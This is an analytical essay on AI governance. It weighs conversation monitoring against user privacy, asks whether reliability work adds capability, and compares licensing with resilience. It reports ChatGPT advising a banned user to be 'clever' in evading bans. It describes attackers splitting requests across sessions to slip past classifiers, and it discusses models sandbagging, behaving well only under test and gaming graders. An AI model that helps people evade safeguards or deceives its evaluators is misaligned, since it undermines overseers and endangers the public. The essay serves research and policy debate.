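AI companies can read most of what their users write. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can store conversations and search them for signs that someone is planning an attack. This lowers the risk of catastrophic misuse and also helps catch ordinary criminals. But the stored conversations also contain details of people's illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished work, and losing control of that information is a near-term harm.

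### From a message to a police report

Suppose somebody asks a model how to make a virus spread more easily. A safety filter, or classifier, checks the request as it arrives and may block the answer. The provider usually stores the exchange so that other programs can compare it with earlier requests. If one of these programs flags the account, a person may read the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter. The provider may then close the account. Providers tell the police only when there are signs that somebody is about to get hurt.

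Providers store exchanges because some attacks don't show up in a single request. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 would work is 1 - 0.99^300, or about 95%. A program that checks each request and then discards it can't connect the attempts.

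### How long the records last

Some businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after it answers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept exchanges with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days even under these contracts.

| Service | How long the provider keeps conversations | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, personal accounts | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training on them | Deleted chats leave storage within 30 days |
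| Anthropic, business use of Fable and Mythos | 30 days | Some eligible businesses can use Fable without storage for now |
| Anthropic, business chats flagged as violations | Up to two years | Classifier scores stay for up to seven years |
| OpenAI, businesses with zero data retention | Not kept after the request | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and its announcement of new consumer terms give the retention periods for personal accounts. Anthropic's privacy pages give the periods for flagged business chats, and its *Covered Models* describes the temporary exemption. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives OpenAI's terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that personal ChatGPT accounts have never had zero data retention.

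Anthropic's longest retention period for ordinary conversations has little to do with safety. The company keeps chats for five years when users let it train on them, and a steady user's five-year record is about 60 times as large as a 30-day one. Users can avoid most of this exposure by refusing permission, and the company can still look for misuse in the 30 days of chats it keeps.

### What monitoring has caught

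Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest public account of what monitoring finds. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of its models' abilities.

One of the fraud cases shows why it helps to look for patterns across conversations. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so no single conversation revealed that the studio was charging lonely people to talk to a program.

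Other cases were closer to catastrophe. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and splitting the work across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic closed the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

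In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, better at spreading and at evading the immune system. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of biologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't sell it. Some of the biologists had links to military institutions. Anthropic banned the platform, but its operator regained access within days and later changed the software to send sensitive questions to more permissive models.

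In that case, the classifier had already blocked the dangerous requests. Through monitoring, Anthropic also learned who was making them and how they had gained access, and it shared this information with governments and other AI companies. The information may be more useful than the bans, since a determined user can open another account.

### Misuse that nobody detects

Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the report can't show how common misuse is. It also can't include misuse that nobody noticed, and it gives no count of innocent people whose conversations reviewers read by mistake. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which could mean that their filters work well or that attackers hid better.

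Anthropic learned of some of the cases from other organizations rather than from its own monitoring. It heard about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, and about fake grassroots posts in Kenya from OpenAI.

Tips like these could help estimate how much monitoring misses. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic found 40 operations by itself and outside investigators, working separately, found 10, of which 4 were already on Anthropic's list, that would suggest that Anthropic finds about 40% of operations and that there were about 100 in total. The real total would probably be higher, because careless operators are easy for everyone to find. But readers would still learn more about how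 well monitoring works from a rough estimate than from another dozen case studies.

### What monitoring costs users

Finding the few dangerous projects means also reading about harmless ones. Anthropic, an American company, searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the five biology cases it chose to publish, Anthropic had read scientists' unpublished plans, but even there it doesn't claim that they intended harm, and it withheld their names to protect them.

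Stored conversations can also reach people the provider never meant to show them to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. Thieves could steal stored chats too. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, wouldn't expose its private questions to the model. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business, which is some evidence that it adopted the rule for safety.

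Identity checks are meant to stop banned users from coming back. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as resale or access from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't. An honest person without the right documents may lose access, and a dissident may have good reasons not to show them. Criminals can steal someone else's documents instead. One group in Anthropic's report sent victims to a fake website that passed them through another company's real identity check, then captured their documents and the verified session. Checks probably stop casual abusers, but they also expose more people's documents to theft.

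### The closed account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, so OpenAI did not tell the police.

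Some of the about a dozen employees who reviewed the account apparently wanted to contact the police, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in the law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account.

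OpenAI had loosened its rules for referrals in the months before the attack. Users no longer have to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider a threat imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June account under the new rules. After the shooting, the company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

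In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

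Some of the conversations have since become public. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes it as saying, "Just be clever about it." If that is accurate, OpenAI could fix part of the problem without any loss of privacy, by training the model not to help people evade its safeguards.

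A shooting that kills eight people is a near-term harm, and so is the loss of privacy, so the argument over reporting users to the police is mostly about weighing one near-term harm against another. It still affects the conflict with preventing catastrophe, because each such case pushes providers to store, read and report more, which affects all users.

The case is also a poor guide to where the threshold should be, since people know about it only because a shooting followed. O'Leary doesn't say in the letter how many other users OpenAI banned for violent content without telling the police, or how many of them later hurt anyone. Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack in February.

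Mistaken reports are likely for the same reason that safety filters mostly block innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a service's 10 million users are planning to kill somebody. If reviewers report 9 of the 10 to the police, along with one in 100,000 of the other users, about 100 of the 109 people reported will be innocent. A looser rule that catches all 10 but also reports one in 10,000 of the others would send the police to about 1,000 innocent people. Many people would accept that to prevent a massacre, but some of those visited will be novelists or angry teenagers, and others will be in a mental health crisis, when the arrival of armed officers can make things worse.

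Fear of being reported may also keep people from asking for help. Someone with violent thoughts who wants to be rid of them might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and the chatbot could direct them to a helpline. If they expect to be reported to the police instead, they may tell nobody. This harm is even harder to measure than undetected misuse, because people who stay silent leave no record.

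### Monitoring that exposes less

Both companies are trying to detect patterns without reading their business customers' conversations. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, keeps the text on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated programs search the text and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI began introducing the system on 22 September 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Anthropic is introducing a similar system this autumn, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The text can stay in the customer's cloud storage, and alerts go to the customer's staff.

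These designs would remove much of the conflict for a bank or a hospital, which wants to know if a thief is using its account. Anthropic's version is weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the alert then goes to the person it is about. The platform behind the chikungunya research used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the ban. Anthropic restricts its current exemption mainly to companies' internal use, which should keep most resellers out.

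OpenAI's version has the opposite weakness. It can act against a dishonest customer, but it can't check whether an alert is mistaken unless the customer hands over the text. A law firm flagged by mistake might have to reveal its clients' secrets or lose access to the model. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the challenges for such systems.

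*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that a program must still unlock the text to scan it, even if no employee can. In August, neither company had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for an alert, so customers were relying on the companies' promises.

Neither system covers personal accounts, so a bank's spreadsheets get better protection than a user's description of a breakdown. Extending the systems to individuals would be difficult because a company has a security team to receive alerts, while an alert about an individual would go either to that user or to the provider.

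Keeping user data for only a short time helps everyone, and 30 days seems reasonable for catching hackers. In Anthropic's report, one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks and another ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. Slower projects, such as a weapons programme, could run longer than 30 days unless something in them raised an alert early.

Limiting long-term storage and human review to a few dangerous subjects looks more promising for personal accounts. A classifier would still have to scan every message, but the provider could quickly discard anything unrelated to biological weapons or serious hacking. People confide in chatbots about anger or despair much more often than about engineering a virus, so this would protect most private conversations while doing little to weaken efforts to prevent catastrophe. Biologists and security workers would bear most of the remaining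 burden, and vetted access could reduce it.

This kind of monitoring would miss people who disguise the subject. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but its safeguards worked less reliably when the operator split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. The monitoring also would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. If society wants providers to look for planned shootings, they will have to read some of what people write in despair.

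### Escape to downloaded models

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can avoid this monitoring, because no provider logs the conversation. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logging used to deter attackers, who risked exposing their methods and targets if a provider later identified them. Once GLM-5.2 was available, they could do similar work in private on eight powerful chips.

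Anthropic's report suggests that monitoring was never a very strong deterrent. Many attackers used Claude despite the logs, often through stolen keys, which made the activity look like somebody else's. But the most cautious attackers would not appear in such a report, so it can't show how many avoided Claude because of the logs. Some people already use both monitored and private models. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences also ran a private model on an internal network.

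Honest people can also avoid monitoring by running a model at home, but a model small enough for that may give worse advice, and nobody will notice if the user is in danger.

The marginal-risk test implies that monitoring does most to prevent catastrophe when it covers abilities that open models don't yet have. Anthropic's 30-day rule partly follows this logic, since it applies only to the company's most capable models. But the rule still covers Fable 5 six months after its release, and open models have trailed closed ones by only about four months in hacking. Anthropic could review whether to keep a model under the rule when an open model catches up with it, and restore zero retention if attackers could do the same work elsewhere without being logged.

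## Making models more reliable also makes them more capable

Monitoring helps against people who misuse a model, but a model can also hurt people who use it as its developer intended. It may invent a court case that a lawyer then cites, or tell a parent to give a small child an adult's dose of medicine. The natural remedy is to make the model more reliable, but it would then also make fewer mistakes if it ever worked against its users.

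Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) develop this argument in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. "Alignment" usually means making AI behave as people want, and they find that the word covers three different aims. Task reliability means a system does what its developer wants. Social judiciousness means a system in actual use doesn't create or worsen harmful trends such as discrimination. Takeover avoidance means a very powerful future system doesn't pursue ends people don't want.

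They also distinguish harms caused by incompetence from those caused by misdirected competence. Policing software that has learned biases from its training data does harm because it does its job badly. A persuasive chatbot does harm in a propagandist's hands because it is good at persuading people, and an AI takeover would do harm because the system was very good at something nobody wanted. People worried about takeover may therefore object to the same improvements that people worried about incompetence want.

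Jha and colleagues accept that some measures serve all three aims, such as filtering training data or having outsiders test models. But they think anyone who claims that the aims broadly agree has to argue for it, and they have found no published argument that does. Tokson and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on those who say the aims conflict. Jha and colleagues' paper contains no experiments, so each step in its examples needs checking.

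### Fewer invented facts

Developers call a model's invented facts hallucinations. The worry about reducing them depends on three links:

1. Training makes the model invent fewer facts. Developers have shown that they can do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so 88% of the time, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. For its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 38 percentage points lower, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported.
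2. The model becomes more capable as a result. This depends on how the developer does it. A model that has learned more facts will do better at anything that relies on them. But Gemini's share of correct answers barely moved between those two versions, from 56% to 55%, according to Artificial Analysis, so the newer model mostly guessed less.
3. The added capability would help a model with bad aims to scheme, which means hiding those aims until it can act on them. This is conjecture. It is plausible, because a schemer needs an accurate picture of the world, but Jha and colleagues offer no measurement of it.

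They present the whole chain as a research question, asking how much measures against hallucination increase the abilities a model would need to scheme.

### Awareness of context

Jha and colleagues' other example is situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and the circumstances it is in. A health chatbot that infers it is talking to a frightened fourteen-year-old in Scotland can give more suitable advice than one that assumes its user is an American adult. Better awareness should therefore prevent some harms of incompetence, though Jha and colleagues say only that it "may".

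The same skill could help a model recognise when somebody is testing it. It might then behave well only during tests, or deliberately score low so that testers underestimate it, which is called sandbagging. A model can't save its good behaviour for tests unless it can tell them from ordinary use, but it is an open question whether training a model to notice a user's age also makes it better at noticing a test. Jha and colleagues ask whether more aware models are also more able to sandbag, but don't answer the question. Whether a model that could sandbag would do so depends on its aims, which training can fail to reveal.

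A model may also gain the dangerous kind of awareness without the useful kind. Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what its user wanted. It also seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If this one commentator's impression is right, Astra has some of the awareness that makes people worry about AI takeover without the kind that helps users.

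A developer could more easily give a chatbot useful knowledge of its circumstances by telling it the user's age and country at the start of each conversation. The model would then need less skill at inferring such things. Testers would have to include the same details in their tests, because leaving them out would reveal that the conversation was a test.

Developers face a similar choice with flattery. A model that agrees with everything a user says can lead them deep into a false theory. According to Jha and colleagues, a developer could give the model better access to facts, so that it can contradict the user, or train it to decline to help develop pseudoscience. Better access to facts might also increase the model's situational awareness. Training it to decline wouldn't obviously have that effect, but it could frustrate someone whose strange theory is right.

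### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured a related link between general capability and scores on safety tests. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, in areas including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined the results into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation.

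They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For every test in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

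| What the test rewards | Name of test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting a type of automatic jailbreak | GCG | -28.4% |
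| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | -66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | -87.5% |

About half of the safety tests mostly tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher truthfulness score and advertise the increase as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

Some companies made this mistake even when a test's creators had tried to prevent it. BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions that lack the information needed to answer them, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. It also includes questions that do contain the information, mainly for comparison. Results on the comparison questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, against -37.3% for the questions meant to reveal bias. Google DeepMind still reported results on the comparison questions as a measure of safety.

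The table contains the best evidence that the conflict can be real. The models that avoided misconceptions best also tended to contain the most knowledge about biological weapons. A regulator who required a high TruthfulQA score would in effect be requiring a more capable model, along with whatever dangerous knowledge it contained.

However, the correlations are better explained by capability raising the honesty score, and they can't show that improving a model's honesty makes it more capable. Low correlations for the tests of unequal treatment also suggest that developers can reduce discrimination without building a more capable model, as Karvonen and Marks did when they neutralised the patterns that tracked race and gender.

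The study covered older models such as Llama 3, and the rankings could look different among today's much stronger ones. Some of the researchers behind it had also helped build the WMDP questions and HarmBench, the set of tasks used for the jailbreak tests, and both came out as hard to misuse for safetywashing. Those researchers had a stake in the result, though that doesn't change the calculations.

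### Admitting ignorance

A developer can make a model give fewer false answers by teaching it more facts or by teaching it to say "I don't know". Only the first obviously makes it more capable.

Ordinary exam scoring discourages "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, even a wild guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and if it loses three points, only above 75%. Training a model with such penalties changes when it answers without teaching it any new facts.

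This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, a property called calibration. Ren and colleagues found that calibration, when measured properly, had little to do with how capable a model was. One popular measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, plus its accuracy multiplied by its error rate. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident but right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0925 because it is right more often.

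Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 20.1%. So making a model more knowledgeable did little to make its confidence trustworthy, and developers have to work on that separately.

Results from autumn 2026 point the same way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the table can derive figures the firm doesn't state directly for four leading models. It uses the October results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for all but Fable 5.2. The last column gives the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right.

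| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable gives fewer wrong answers than Opus because it knows more, even though it guesses at least as readily when it doesn't know. Argon knows the least but gives the fewest wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59%, higher than any of these four, although only Fable 5.2 beat it on factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

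Very small models can also be good at declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, had a guessing rate of 8%, the third lowest on the test. Carbon's guessing rate rose from 4% at its medium reasoning setting to 11% at its high one. Newer models can also do worse than older ones. Jha and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, invented facts about people more often than the earlier GPT-4.5.

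Overall ability doesn't explain the differences either. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that, on an older version of the test, Argon guessed 15% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 51%, although the two had the same overall score. The comparison is imperfect because the firm's overall score also rewards models for not guessing, which counts for 5% of the total in the score's current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

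A low guessing rate can make a model less useful. A model that declined every question would never invent anything, but nobody would use it. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon did, and some of that gain may have come from attempting questions that Argon had declined. A good guess is often better than no answer for a user who can check it, but usually not for someone deciding how much medicine to take.

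Teaching a model to admit ignorance therefore removes most of this conflict, because it reduces false answers without adding knowledge. Some conflict may remain, because an AI agent that notices its own uncertainty can stop and check before continuing. This may let it work for longer without help, which would make it more dangerous if it had bad aims. A test of factual questions can't measure that effect. The conflict is stronger when a developer reduces errors by building a more knowledgeable model, but companies already have many other reasons to build such models, so the demand for reliability probably adds only a little pressure.

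### Human feedback and the race to build AI

Reliability could also make catastrophe more likely by making AI easier to sell. This argument is usually about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and developers use it to make models less abusive and better at following instructions. Critics say it also turned an awkward research tool into a popular product and so started a race among AI developers.

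Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems.

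A critic in the comments found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, and wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic's best guess was that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion in extra research funding, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The critic credited most of that to RLHF.

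The $10 billion figure is a guess, and the comparison with GPT-3 is too simple because ChatGPT was also free and had a chat window that anyone could use. Ren and colleagues' results give Christiano some support, since a few of the best models without chat training scored higher on MT-Bench than many models with it. But a benchmark score doesn't show what the public would have adopted, and the critic's explanation of that is more natural.

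A better defence is that somebody else would have done the same work. Another commenter noted that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning, and thought he would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". The commenter also thought that if the industry ever did without RLHF, it would most likely be because cruder methods worked just as well. This defence applies the marginal-risk test to research. If it is right, the safety researchers didn't cause the race but brought it forward by some months, and there is no way to find out how many.

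The critics' argument would also rule out almost any improvement that customers notice, because such improvements make a model easier to sell. Teaching a model to admit ignorance is one example, since a bank won't buy a chatbot that invents the terms of a loan. A developer who applied the argument consistently would have to leave products faulty on purpose. Those faults would hurt people, and nobody could measure how much they delayed AI development.

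A better question is which faults companies will fix without help. Christiano himself doesn't think work on RLHF is automatically good, and wants alignment research to address real alignment problems. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on the faults that remain or get worse as models grow. By that standard, a safety researcher in 2024 would have done better to work on models' tendency to flatter users than on their tendency to repeat common misconceptions.

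## Restricting who may build advanced AI, and the concentration of power

If a race pushes companies to build AI faster than they can make it safe, governments could limit who may build it or how quickly. Some of the people in the race want this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that these workers wanted Washington's help with a plan to slow down. But limiting who may build the most capable AI also gives more power to those still allowed to build it.

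### How restrictions work and whom they favour

Licensing lets officials turn away a careless developer before it builds or sells a dangerous model. A model needs a licence if its training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. This number is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but a regulator can estimate it before the model exists. A pause stops all work above the threshold while researchers improve safeguards. In an agreement between laboratories, each slows down if the others do too, so that none falls behind by being careful.

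Licences favour large companies because much of the cost of applying is the same for everyone. If an application costs $10 million, that is 0.05% of annual sales for a company that sells $20 billion of AI services, but 20% for one that sells $50 million.

A pause protects the leading companies if they can keep selling their existing models. Limits on hardware have a similar effect. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. Companies that already own data centres would then control a scarce resource and could charge rivals more to use it.

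With little competition, users would face worse prices and terms. Businesses that disliked Anthropic's 30-day storage rule could move to another provider, but that would be harder if only two companies had licences. Restrictions can also give officials too much power. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would require federal testing before deployment and a study of options including nationalisation.

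### The argument for resilience

The best-known case against restricting who may build advanced AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations adapt slowly. They think this will give people time to learn from accidents and keep control.

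Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI, including licences, export controls and bans on open weights. They doubt that these policies can work for long, because knowledge of how to train models is already widespread, the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, and criminals ignore licensing rules. To keep the restrictions effective, a government would have to watch more and more people.

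They also think that trying to restrict who may build advanced AI does damage. With fewer developers, more hospitals, banks and offices depend on the same few models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can use it against everyone who relies on it. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread quickly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers outside the leading companies would have the access they need to study safety. And a society that relies on keeping AI scarce may neglect its other defences and have little protection if somebody steals a model's weights.

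Their alternative is resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They would strengthen email filters and web browsers against phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, because a model asked to write a polite message has no information about what the sender will do with it. To guard against biological weapons, they would tighten control of dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

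Events in 2026 support parts of the case against restricting who may build advanced AI. Open models came within about four months of closed ones in hacking ability, so restricting the leading American developers would not have kept those skills scarce for long. Asawa and Gonzalez warn in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that restriction would turn a few companies into single points of failure for everything built on their models. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June illustrated this risk, although officials rather than an attacker caused the withdrawal.

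The premise of slow change looks weaker than it did in 2025, because METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But that estimate concerns progress inside a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mostly about how fast everyone else adopts AI. A hospital, for example, can take years to adopt a model, even if the developer replaces that model within months.

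### Where resilience fails

Resilience depends on surviving one disaster and repairing the damage before the next, but a new pathogen might spread too fast for that. If infections doubled every five days and a vaccine took 100 days to reach people, one case could double 20 times, to about a million, before the vaccine arrived. Masks, isolation and early detection would slow the spread, but a government has to prepare them beforehand.

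In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers whether AI favours attackers or defenders for each threat in turn. He thinks AI will end up helping defenders more in cybersecurity, because it makes fixing software cheap and gives small organisations a round-the-clock security team. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees a model's refusals as a way to "buy time" for building better defences, since open models will eventually make the information available anyway.

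Much of the disagreement comes down to whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Take developers who each have a 1% chance in a given year of releasing a disastrously unsafe model, independently of one another:

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | about 3% | one in a million |
| 20 | about 18% | practically zero |

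Having more developers makes people safer if the danger is that every hospital loses its AI service on the same day. It makes disaster likelier if the danger is a model that helps somebody start a pandemic, because one failure is enough. The figures are only an illustration, and competition could also raise the 1% if rivals cut corners to get ahead, or lower it if they expose each other's faults. But the table shows how two people who worry about different dangers can reach opposite conclusions about the same licence without either making a mistake.

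The two sides have since found that they agree on much. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems build ever more capable and less trustworthy successors. Both sides accepted that existing AI is a normal technology, and that an AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency, audits and governments that understand the industry, and thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. They also wanted governments to watch for a company secretly using AI to make very rapid progress.

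Hardly any of that requires limiting who may build AI. Governments could act on it now with support from both sides, but the dispute over licences and pauses would remain, because the two groups still disagree about the forecast on which those policies depend.

### Whether safety rules have favoured large firms

Critics often say that big AI companies want regulation because it shuts out rivals. There is little direct evidence yet on whether it does. The first American state law on catastrophic risk has been in force for less than a year, and nobody has measured its effect on competition.

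The nearest good evidence comes from privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the technology that websites bought from outside suppliers around the time Europe's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. A week after the regulation took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for EU residents, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change faded by the end of that year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely. So a rule meant to protect people strengthened the largest firms, at least for a while. An AI safety law might not do the same, since the privacy rules applied to companies of every size.

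State AI laws mostly spare small companies. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. A draft federal bill also defines "large frontier developer" separately from other developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Under rules like these, a start-up avoids most of the costs its biggest rivals pay.

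Compute thresholds exempt fewer companies than they seem to. A modern AI chip in a typical training run does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that is roughly $14 million, and 10^26 operations cost about ten times as much. Many start-ups could raise the smaller sum. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, but it also misses a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to do more with less computing.

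Revenue thresholds have a different gap: a start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a very dangerous model and stay exempt from the heaviest duties. An exemption that protects competition leaves in place some of the risk the law was meant to prevent, and a legislature can't avoid this just by choosing a better threshold. It could instead base the strictest duties on what a model can do and help small developers pay for the tests.

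The companies' lobbying is mixed evidence of whether they want strict licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into national law. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives have also led lobbying through Leading the Future, a political fund that presses for policies friendly to the industry. OpenAI seems more likely to welcome rules it can already meet than to want strict licensing. A draft statute by Dean Ball, who now works on strategy at OpenAI, asserts that differing state rules impede competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities", but it presents this as a finding for Congress to adopt and gives no data.

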